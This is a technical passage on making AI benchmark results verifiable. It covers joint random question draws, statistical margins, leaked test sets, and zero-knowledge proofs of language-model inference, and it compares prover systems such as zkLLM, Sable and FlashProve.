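Suppose the evaluator holds 10,000 sealed questions. It first publishes the Merkle root of the numbered list, so that it cannot reorder the questions later. The developer then picks a secret random number a, and the evaluator picks b. Each publishes the hash of a salt, its own name and its number. Only when both hashes are public do the two parties reveal what is behind them. If a is 7,312 and b is 4,905, the sum is 12,217. Dropping the ten-thousands gives question 2,217. In general,

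question number = (a + b) mod 10,000.

If b is random and independent of a, every question is equally likely, whatever number the developer chose. The same is true if a is random and independent of b, so each party has to trust only its own number. Without the hashes, whichever party announced its number second could choose it to get the question it wanted. The name inside the hash stops one party from copying the other's commitment and later copying the reveal.

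To draw 500 questions, the parties choose much larger numbers and combine them in the same way. They then hash the combined number with 1, then with 2, and so on, skipping repeated question numbers, until they have 500. The combined number can also serve as the nonce in the seed rule.

The party that reveals last learns the outcome first and can refuse to continue, so the rules should count a developer's refusal as a failed test. A refusal by the evaluator at least leaves an unopened commitment on the public record. The joint draw also doesn't stop an evaluator from secretly giving the developer the whole pool before step 2.

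A developer may reasonably ask whether the sealed questions are sound, given what OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) describe an audit for this in *TRUCE*, a Microsoft Research system for testing models on private benchmarks. The owner commits to each question separately, and an auditor inspects 100 chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of the questions in the pool were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The owner should retire those 100 questions afterward, because the auditor has seen them.

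### How much 500 questions can show

A fresh draw is a sample, so its score is an estimate. If a model answers 500 fresh questions and gets a share p = 0.62 of them right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/500) = √(0.62 × 0.38/500) ≈ 0.0217, or 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, to each side, so the developer can claim a score between about 57.7% and 66.3%. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions, and a margin of one point requires about 9,000. For two models tested on separate draws of 500 questions, the margin on the difference between their scores is about six points. Testing both on the same questions usually reduces that margin, because an unusually hard draw lowers both scores, but both developers must then commit to their models before the questions are drawn.

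The interval assumes that the developer tested one model. Suppose the developer instead commits to 27 models, the number of private variants Meta had on LMArena, and tests each on its own draw of 500 questions. If all 27 would score 62% in the long run, the best will score about 66.3% on average, and there is about a one in two chance that at least one will exceed the top of the 95% interval. Publishing the best score would then overstate that model's accuracy by more than four points on average, even though every proof is valid.

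A developer with many commitments needs only one draw to get a favorable result. Once it has seen the questions, it can run all its committed models in private and prove only the best result. The developer should therefore name a single commitment before each draw, and the evaluator should publish every draw, including those that ended without a score. If the developer wants to enter 27 models and report the best, a simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by 27, which widens the margin for each model from 4.3 to about 6.8 points.

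### Questions that can be used only once

To prove an answer, the developer has to run the model on the question, so the developer sees the question. After one round of testing, the evaluator has to assume that the next model was trained on the questions. Ordinary testing through an API has the same problem. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have passed test data, about 4.7 million samples, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

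According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a test owner who gives prompts to a developer under a contract not to keep them must trust the developer to comply. The owner cannot avoid this by running the test itself, because developers will not hand over their weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. Their solution is to run the model and the test inside trusted hardware.

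Some benchmarks hide as much of the test as they can. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, has a public leaderboard but keeps its items private and releases only examples that it does not use for scoring, which makes its results somewhat harder to reproduce. *DEP* (2026) keeps the answers and the grading on the benchmark's server, so whoever runs the model never sees the answer key. But a developer that has seen the questions can work out the answers before the next round. Details of a hidden grader can also get into a model. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote out grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be lucky guesses.

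Secure multi-party computation would let the owner keep the questions private. It allows two parties to compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. They often do this by splitting each secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, one for each party. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

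Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on a test of 5,153 items. Each item took 12.3 seconds, against 0.05 seconds for an unprotected run. The whole test would take about 18 hours, which is tolerable, but the two machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, or 39 gigabytes per item. The protocol they used also assumes that both parties follow the instructions, which is more reasonable for a hospital and a software firm than for a developer under suspicion. More demanding protocols don't need this assumption, but the developer would still have to prove that the weights it used were the ones it had committed to. The main alternative, homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, is far from ready for modern language models, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

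The simplest solution is to use new questions in each round. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench collect recently released questions and programming problems. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for testing Chinese language models, samples a unique test set for each round from a pool of 9 million items. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. Rankings seem more stable. When Xiao and Cheng replaced the published questions with newly generated equivalents, the new ranking of their 47 models had a correlation of 0.972 with the original.

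Disposable questions also suit cryptographic proofs best, because the evaluator can publish the questions and answers after the round so that anyone can check both the proofs and the marks. With a sealed pool, outsiders have to trust the evaluator's marks.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests models on newly published text instead of questions written for the test. It measures how well a model predicts the text, which is equivalent to how far the model could compress it. Any article published after the weight commitment could serve as a test item.

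### zkLLMPoT

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that combines this kind of measurement with the order of commit, draw, run and prove. The auditor first chooses an objective, which is a formula that turns the model's predictions into a single number, and a range of acceptable values for that number. The auditor sends the text sequences only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then runs the model on the sequences and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights give the stated value.

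The default objective is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced the average loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. This corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from about 27% to 37%. The auditor can substitute other objectives, such as the loss on the correct answers to a set of questions, or the difference in loss between two groups of texts. The acceptable range must be calibrated for each new task.

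The reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. These figures are estimates rather than timings of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed the main types of operation separately on one A100 graphics processor, using synthetic numbers in arrays of the right size, and added up the times for each model, interpolating some of them. The totals leave out the weight commitment, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the rate they report, about half an hour for 13 billion weights. The developer makes this commitment once per model.

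Each figure also covers only one sequence of 512 tokens. If each question and its answer fitted into one sequence, proving 500 answers from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 hours on one processor. As with Sable and FlashProve, the proof applies to an integer version of the model.

The system proves how well the finished model does on text that the developer could not have known when it committed to the model, provided the auditor kept that text secret. It proves nothing about the training steps or the training data, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. In the published protocol, the auditor alone chooses the text sequences, so a third party has to trust that the auditor kept them secret. Drawing the sequences jointly from text published after the commitment would remove most of the need for that trust.

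## How a zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer works

Once the evaluator has drawn the questions, the developer runs the committed model on them and must prove each answer. A language model first turns every token into a row of numbers, 5,120 of them in the open model Qwen2.5-32B. The rows then pass through a series of layers, 64 in that model. Each layer multiplies the rows by matrices of weights and applies a few other functions in between. A final matrix product gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the decoding rule uses these scores to pick the next token. The developer must prove that it carried out each operation correctly and used the result in the next one.

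### Turning floating-point numbers into integers

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Because of the rounding, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

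The order in which a graphics processor performs arithmetic operations depends on the program and on how many requests the processor handles together. The same weights and question can therefore give slightly different scores on two runs, and Solberg notes that one different token changes every later one. A proof needs an equation that is either true or false, so the developer first has to define the model in arithmetic that has only one right answer.

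*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) converts the numbers in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, to integers by multiplying each one by a power of two and rounding. With a scale of 2⁸ = 256, 0.37 becomes 95 and 1.5 becomes 384. Their product is 36,480, which has a scale of 2¹⁶. Dividing by 256 and rounding returns it to the original scale as 143, which represents about 0.559, compared with the true product of 0.555. Sable, Solberg's system, limits weights to integers between −127 and 127, with one scale for each column of a matrix. It applies the scales only after adding up the products, so the sum before scaling is exact regardless of the order of addition.

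Proof systems also need to divide, and dividing one integer by another often leaves a fraction. They therefore work in a finite field, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. After each operation, they keep only the remainder from dividing by p. If p is 7, then 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so 5 serves as one third. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, slightly less than 2³¹, so each number fits into a single machine word.

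A field this small creates an opening for cheating, because two integers that differ by a multiple of p look the same. Suppose the prover has to divide 1,000 by 16 and round, with halves going up. The right answer is 63. Solberg's rule for an answer c is that

1,000 + 8 − 16c

must lie between 0 and 15. For c = 63 it is 0, while c = 62 gives 16 and fails. But c = 133,169,215 also passes, because 16 times that number is p + 1,007, which leaves a remainder of 1,007, and 1,008 − 1,007 = 1. The proof must therefore also show that c itself is small. Solberg attaches limits of this kind to every operation so that no equation can be true in the field and false for ordinary integers. Systems with much larger primes avoid most of this trouble, because any intermediate value of the model fits below p, but their arithmetic is slower.

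Rounding to integers makes the model somewhat less accurate. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. According to Solberg, the integer model in FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Rounding affects test scores less. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K. Both gaps are smaller than the 4.3-point margin of error for a random sample of 500 questions.

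Song objects that a provider who serves the floating-point model to customers will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, because the integer version would have given a different one. This objection is serious for everyday API traffic but matters less for a benchmark, because the developer can run the whole test on the integer version and report that version's score.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

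Matrix products account for most of the arithmetic in a language model, and checking one is much easier than computing it. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and suppose someone claims that the product AB is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Instead of multiplying the matrices, a verifier can pick a vector, such as (1, 2), and multiply both sides of the claim by it:

B · (1, 2) = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

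A · (17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

C · (1, 2) = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two sides are equal. If the claimed matrix had 51 instead of 50, the last line would give (63, 145) and the check would fail.

A prover who knew the vector in advance could still pass this check by also changing 43 to 41, since 41 + 2 × 51 is also 143. The verifier therefore has to choose the vector at random after the prover has fixed C. If each entry of the vector is a random element of a field with p elements, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

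Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 50 million.

But the verifier needs B for this check, and in a language model B holds the secret weights. Wang solves this by having the prover carry out a similar check inside the proof. This version uses powers of a single random number instead of a random vector, and the number of constraints grows roughly with the number of entries in the two input matrices instead of the number of multiplications. Many systems built for language models use a different method, called sumcheck.

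### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck is a dialogue in which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a long sum, while the verifier does only a few short calculations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used it to prove that the matrix products in language models with up to 13 billion weights were computed correctly.

The protocol needs each matrix in the form of a polynomial. Number the rows and columns from 0, and let Ã(i, k) be the polynomial that gives the entry of A in row i and column k and contains no variable squared. There is exactly one such polynomial for each matrix. In the example above,

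Ã(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

B̃(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j

C̃(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

For i = 1 and k = 0, Ã gives 3, the lower left entry of A. The polynomials also have values where the matrices have no entries, such as i = 2. If C really is the product of A and B, then

C̃(i, j) = Ã(i, 0) · B̃(0, j) + Ã(i, 1) · B̃(1, j)

holds for every i and j in the field. The dialogue then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks i = 2 and j = 3 at random, and the prover claims that C̃(2, 3) = 100.
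2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = Ã(2, k) · B̃(k, 3), multiplied out as 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks k = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144.
5. The prover states that Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

If the prover had used the false matrix with 51 in the corner, C̃(2, 3) would be 106, and the prover would need a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 43 + 18k + 2k². At k = 4 this gives 147, but the true values of Ã and B̃ still multiply to 144. Two different polynomials of degree two can agree at no more than two points, so a false polynomial passes the check at a random k with probability at most 2 divided by the size of the field.

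Real matrices need more rounds. If A has 4,096 columns, the sum has 4,096 terms, and k becomes a binary number with twelve digits, k₁ to k₁₂. In the first round, the prover leaves k₁ as a variable, adds up the terms over all values of the other eleven digits and sends the resulting polynomial in k₁. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then replaces k₁ with a random field element. The sum that remains has 2,048 terms. After twelve rounds there is no sum left, only a claim about one value of Ã and one of B̃. Each round has an error of at most 2 divided by the field size, so all twelve together have an error of at most

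24 / (field size).

The random choice of i and j at the start adds an error of similar size.

In a field of about 2³¹ elements, the error of a twelve-round sumcheck, 24 divided by the field size, is about one in 89 million. That is too high for a proof with very many random choices, particularly if the prover can retry in private. Sable therefore draws the verifier's random numbers for sumcheck from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which lowers the error to roughly one in 10³⁶. Each element of the larger field consists of four elements of the smaller one, much as a complex number consists of two real numbers.

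The last step of the dialogue leaves two values for the prover to justify. B̃(4, 3) = 16 is a claim about the weights, and the prover has to show that it matches the weight commitment. Ã(2, 4) = 9 is a claim about the numbers that the previous operation fed into the matrix product. The prover justifies it with a proof of that operation, which leads to a claim about the operation before it. The proof continues backwards through the model until it reaches the tokens of the question, which the verifier knows.

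ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise these techniques, notes that sumcheck by itself is not zero-knowledge. In the example, the prover's message reveals that Ã(2, 0) · B̃(0, 3) is 40, which is information about the weights. The prover can hide such values by committing to a random polynomial in advance and adding it to the real one. Sun and colleagues report that a zero-knowledge version of sumcheck takes hardly any extra computation.

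### Lookup arguments for everything else

Sumcheck works on additions and multiplications, but a model also needs exponentials, square roots and comparisons. One solution is to publish a table that lists every permitted input to a function, such as the exponential, with its rounded output. The prover then uses a proof called a lookup argument to show that each secret pair of input and output appears in the table, without revealing which row it used.

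The version in zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues call tlookup, relies on an identity between fractions. Suppose the secret list is 2, 5, 2 and the table contains the numbers 1 to 5. The prover counts how often it used each table entry, which here is twice for 2, once for 5 and never for the others. Then

1/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5) + 1/(X + 2) = 2/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 5)

for every X at which the fractions exist. At X = 3, both sides are 0.525. If the list contained a 6, the left side would have a term 1/(X + 6), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right. The prover commits to the list and the counts, the verifier picks X at random, and a false identity fails with near certainty. To look up a pair instead of a single number, the prover first combines input and output into one number using another random value from the verifier.

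Earlier lookup arguments required the prover to work through the list in order. In tlookup, the prover can compute all the fractions at once and add them up with sumcheck, which suits graphics processors.

In a small field, the identity can hold even if a prover uses a forbidden number. If the prover used the same one exactly p times, its fractions would add up to p/(X + 6), which is 0 in the field. This is possible in practice: Solberg estimates that one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times more than Sable's p. To prevent this, Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and proves each group with its own counts.

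Lookups can also prove that a number lies within a range, as the rounding rule requires, by using a table of the permitted numbers. Range proofs also handle comparisons. To prove that a token has the highest score in a vocabulary of 152,064, the prover shows that its score minus any other token's score is never negative. For square roots, which models use to keep the size of each row steady, Wang has the prover supply the root. If the prover gives 7 as the root of 51, rounded down, the proof checks that 7² ≤ 51 < 8², which takes only multiplication and comparison.

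### Softmax in zkLLM

Attention is the part of a layer in which each token draws on information from the tokens before it. The model computes a score for each earlier token. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

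A single table cannot cover this, because each share depends on all the scores in the row. For a row of three 16-bit scores, the table would need 2⁴⁸ entries, or about 280 trillion. Sun and colleagues' second technique, zkAttn, uses only small tables.

1. The prover multiplies two matrices, the queries and the keys, to get the scores, and proves the product with sumcheck.
2. It subtracts a constant from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 without any division. In the example the constant is 2.408, which leaves −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408.
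3. It splits each of these numbers into digits and looks up each digit separately. For 1.408 this gives e⁻¹ · e⁻⁰·⁴ · e⁻⁰·⁰⁰⁸ ≈ 0.368 × 0.670 × 0.992 ≈ 0.245. Four tables of ten rows replace one table of 10,000.
4. It proves that the shares in the row add up to 1, apart from rounding.
5. It multiplies the shares by a third matrix, the values, and proves this product with sumcheck as well.

Every share shrinks as the subtracted constant grows, so only one constant gives a total of 1. Because of this, the fourth step is enough to show that 2.408 was the right constant, and the prover doesn't have to prove it directly, which would require a logarithm.

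Splitting numbers into digits is common in such systems. Peng and colleagues describe another design that handles softmax, normalisation and several other functions by cutting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. The alternative is to use bigger tables. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, used tables of 65,536 rows and found no measurable loss in how well the models predicted text, though the models were small.

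Sable has a single exponential table with about 8.4 million entries and subtracts the highest score in the row before each lookup. The table has no entries for negative inputs, so if the prover subtracts a number below the highest score, at least one lookup fails. The prover must also show that the number it subtracted is one of the scores in the row.

### Matching the proof to the weight commitment

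After all the sumchecks, the prover still has to justify claims such as B̃(4, 3) = 16. The weight commitment in the earlier examples was a hash of the weights, and in principle the prover could recompute that hash inside the proof. But SHA-256 mixes bits in ways that are awkward to express as field arithmetic. A single use adds about 25,000 constraints, by the estimate in *NanoZK*, and a large model would need billions.

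Developers therefore use a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover show the value of a committed polynomial at one point without revealing the rest. It works because such a value is just a weighted sum of the matrix entries:

B̃(4, 3) = 6 · 5 − 9 · 6 − 8 · 7 + 12 · 8 = 16

The factors 6, −9, −8 and 12 depend only on the point (4, 3), so the verifier can compute them. Sun and colleagues use a scheme called Hyrax, in which adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. The verifier can so combine commitments to the hidden numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8 using these factors to get a commitment to their weighted sum. The prover then only has to show that this commitment contains 16. Hyrax groups the entries, so the commitment to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 4,096 parts instead of 16.8 million.

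Sable builds its commitment from hashes instead. It encodes each block of weights as a list twice as long and puts the list into a Merkle tree. The code ensures that the lists for any two different blocks differ in more than half of their places. A prover that changed even one weight would therefore have to change more than half of the list, and a verifier who checks 153 random places would almost certainly notice.

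The proof must also show that each operation received the right input. Otherwise, a prover could prove the first layer on the real question and the second on numbers of its own choosing. For each matrix product, Wang's framework for DeepSeek-V3 requires that the input equals the output of the previous operation, the product is correct, and the weights match the published hash. *NanoZK* gives each layer its own proof and links neighbouring proofs by including in both a commitment to the numbers passed between the layers. This lets several machines prove different layers at the same time. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a reusable proof for each type of operation that developers can rearrange for other architectures.

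### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

So far the proof has been a conversation, with the verifier supplying a random number at every step. In a zkSNARK, hashes replace these numbers, by a technique called the Fiat–Shamir method. Whenever the prover needs a random number, it hashes everything up to that point and uses the result. In the sumcheck example,

k = H(question ‖ answer ‖ weight commitment ‖ earlier messages ‖ g).

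The prover writes all its messages into one file. A reader recomputes the hashes, gets the same numbers and runs the checks the verifier would have run in the conversation.

A false polynomial g passes only if k is one of the few points where g agrees with the true polynomial. The prover cannot choose g to suit k, because any change to g also changes the hash and gives a new, unpredictable k. The hash has to include everything the prover chooses. If it leaves out the answer, for example, the prover might be able to adjust the answer after learning k.

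The prover can still make repeated attempts in private, which it could not do with a live verifier. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most about Qε. An error of one in 89 million would be too high here, since an ordinary computer can calculate 89 million hashes in minutes. Solberg gives Sable's error as 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, taking into account a small puzzle that the prover must solve each time. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, a cheating prover would have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success, or about one in nine trillion.

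### Proving a whole reply in one pass

Each token of a reply becomes part of the input for the next, so the obvious way to prove a 100-token reply is to make 100 proofs, one per token. For a 900-token question, the first proof would cover 900 positions and the last would cover 999, for a total of 94,950 positions across all 100 proofs.

The prover can do much better because it already has the finished reply. In attention, the causal mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so the numbers the model computes at position 950 are the same whether the text stops there or continues. The prover can therefore run the question and reply through the model in a single pass over 999 positions and get the scores for every next token at once. The pass leaves out the last token because no token follows it. For each of the 100 positions that predict the reply's tokens, the prover then shows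 that the decoding rule picks the token that actually follows.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, two families of open models. According to the paper, expressing the generation loop itself as constraints would either make the number of constraints grow with the square of the reply's length or require a computationally heavy simulation of computer memory.

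*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its one-pass proof of 512 tokens from GPT-2 was 767 times faster to produce than with *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system for the same model. If *zkGPT* needs a separate proof for each token, the number of proofs alone could account for most of that difference.

The method works only if later tokens don't change the earlier numbers at all. Converting the numbers to integers can break this condition. If the prover chose one scale to fit the largest number in the whole text, an unusually large number in the last sentence would change the rounding in the first sentence. Sable sets its variable scales separately for each token, so later tokens can't affect them. Wang, Lou and colleagues derive their scales from the weights alone. They also prove that their conversion works for every possible input, so an honest prover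 never has to abort, whereas one using Sable occasionally must.

One pass still takes a lot of computation for very long texts, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. According to Solberg, attention makes up about half of the work at 16,384 tokens.

### Adding tool calls

When a model uses tools, the finished text contains tokens that the model did not write, such as search results or the output of a program. The one-pass proof treats these tokens as additional input, so a developer could invent search results and still produce a valid proof.

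Wang and colleagues close this gap in zkAgent by attaching a smaller proof to each tool result. For a program, the prover uses a zkVM, which proves that the program ran correctly and produced a given output. If every program that GPT-6 Astra wrote in the PRO-LONG harness had such a proof, a verifier would not have to rerun the programs. For information from the web, zkAgent uses zkTLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic and confirms a server's identity, and zkTLS turns a record of an encrypted connection into evidence that a particular server sent a particular text. zkAgent then combines the proof of the transcript and the proofs of the tool results into a single proof.

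*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a system that lets the developer choose the type of evidence for each part of an agent. A public document lists the parts and the evidence each one requires, which can be a cryptographic proof, a statement from trusted hardware or a notarised record of a TLS connection. This choice is useful when the agent calls a model through someone else's API, because only the model's owner could make a zero-knowledge proof of the model's computation.

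Evidence from a TLS connection shows where a text came from, but the text may still be false. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results from FlashProve-Next's guarantees. In a benchmark, a developer could therefore set up a website with the answers and have the model look them up there. To prevent this, the harness has to specify which servers the model may contact.

### Mixture-of-experts models

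In the models described so far, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights, or 4%, for each token.

The experts that the model does not choose for a token contribute nothing to the result, so the prover doesn't have to compute or prove anything for them. The developer still has to commit to the weights of every expert, so that it can't replace one later, but it makes this commitment only once.

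The proof must show that the model chose the right experts. A small matrix of weights, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token. In Sable's version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the model combines their results in proportions that depend on the scores. The prover uses sumcheck to prove the router's matrix product, then must show that none of the other 120 experts scored higher than the lowest of the chosen eight. Sable breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered expert. Without these checks, the prover could choose experts that led to a particular answer while still computing every matrix product correctly.

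The saving in proving time is smaller than the share of unused weights suggests. A text of 4,096 tokens sends an average of 256 tokens to each of the 128 experts, so the prover has to process nearly all the experts' weights at least once, even though each token uses only a sixteenth of the experts. Sable's proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B took 70% as long as its proof for the similarly sized Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights for every token. According to Solberg's own comparison, FlashProve needs much less time than Sable for each weight in use, so some of Sable's overhead comes from its design.

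Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the model's structure and that only the weights are private. Song also wants to hide the number and size of the layers, whether the model has experts, and which experts it chose for each token. The prover must then prove that it followed the router's scores without revealing which experts' weights it used.

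## What the proofs cost and how near they are to frontier models

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a network of 250,000 weights. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The table shows the main systems since 2024, with the approximate date of each set of figures. Song and Solberg compiled most of the early figures. Anthropic's report, as relayed by Infobae, is the source for the speed given for the start-up Attestable and for the figures for VerInf, an earlier prover that also ran on Maverick.

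| System | Date | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof | Time to check it | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 2024 | GPT-2, 81 million | 128 virtual CPU cores | one run in 61 minutes | — | — | its developers |
| zkLLM | 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | one A100 | 2.6 | — | — | Sun and colleagues |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | one run in 21.8 s | — | — | Qu and colleagues |
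| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | several machines | 31 | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| VerInf | by November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | — | 0.02 | — | — | as Anthropic reports it |
| Attestable | August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 | 53 to 77 | — | — | the company |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 | 110 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Anthropic |
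| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 41 to 65 | 141 to 363 MB | 19 to 40 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | November 2026 | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | one RTX 6000D | one reply in 7.5 minutes | 8.4 MB | 11 s | Song |

Apart from VerInf's, these figures come from the people who built the systems, and the rows are hard to compare because the models, text lengths and hardware all differ. Solberg makes some of them comparable by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights that each token uses. Rearranged, this gives a rule for estimating other cases:

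GPU time ≈ r × (weights used per token) × (tokens).

The value of r is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. By this measure, proving became roughly fifty times faster in two years, though newer graphics processors account for part of the gain. VerInf took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Maverick, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster on the same model.

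Attestable's figures are the hardest to judge. The company launched on 11 August 2026 with $20 million of funding and claimed that it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results and accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens. It has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, it has also not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, so outsiders cannot check its claim of 100-bit security either. Its speed figures mean little without that analysis, because a prover can run faster by proving less.

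### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, a way to "sign" a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, the company credits its model Claude with the improvements that made the system fast. One danger the researchers had in mind was that, to raise its benchmark scores, a laboratory could secretly run a more expensive model than the one it names, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. The article adds that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

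A developer using FlashProve first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. The verifier downloads this 6.5 MB commitment once. The prover then works on batches of 24 texts, each up to 1,024 tokens long including the question, and finishes a batch in 223 seconds on one H100 with 24 CPU cores, which works out to 110 tokens a second. The 400 billion weights do not fit in the card's 80 GB of memory, so the prover keeps them in the host machine and streams them through the card a few at a time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* puts the host memory at about 290 GB, which a single large server can provide. The developer has to make a new hiding commitment after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts.

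Anthropic measured the overhead at 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and at 94 times under the heaviest load. In this comparison vLLM was only processing prompts, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Enter.co describes the baseline more broadly, as serving the model without proofs. A token of a reply takes more GPU time than a token of a prompt, because a model reads all the tokens of a prompt at once but writes its reply one token at a time.

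Sable's overhead depends heavily on the baseline. Its proof of 4,096 tokens takes 71 times as long as its own inference engine needs to read them. The same engine generates 428.5 tokens a second when it handles 32 requests together, so generating 4,096 tokens would take about 9.6 seconds of GPU time, and the proof takes about ten times that. For a benchmark where the model writes long answers, the lower ratio is the relevant one, if the prover can handle texts of that length.

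FlashProve can't. Its most serious restriction is its limit of 1,024 tokens. It also supports only mixture-of-experts models and deterministic decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, and it hides the weights but not the architecture. The restriction to deterministic decoding looks easiest to remove. When Solberg proved a reply sampled at random under the seed rule, the proof took no longer than one for deterministic decoding.

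Anthropic made all the measurements of FlashProve. An outsider with an H100 could repeat them, because Anthropic published the code and a slower, formally verified checker, and anyone can download Maverick's weights. In the repository, Anthropic describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact.

### The integer version and the served model

FlashProve proves what an integer version of Maverick would write. To see how this differs from ordinary use, Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies generated by conventional floating-point software, token by token, with the integer version's choices. According to Ticong, none of the 192 replies matched at every token. The researchers scored these replies without making full proofs.

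The result is less surprising than it sounds. If the two versions differed at 6.8% of positions, the lower of FlashProve's two rates on Wikipedia text, and each position were independent, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout with probability

(1 − 0.068)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or about once in 1,100 replies. A model's own replies are probably easier to predict than an encyclopedia, so the true figure may be higher, but long replies will still rarely match.

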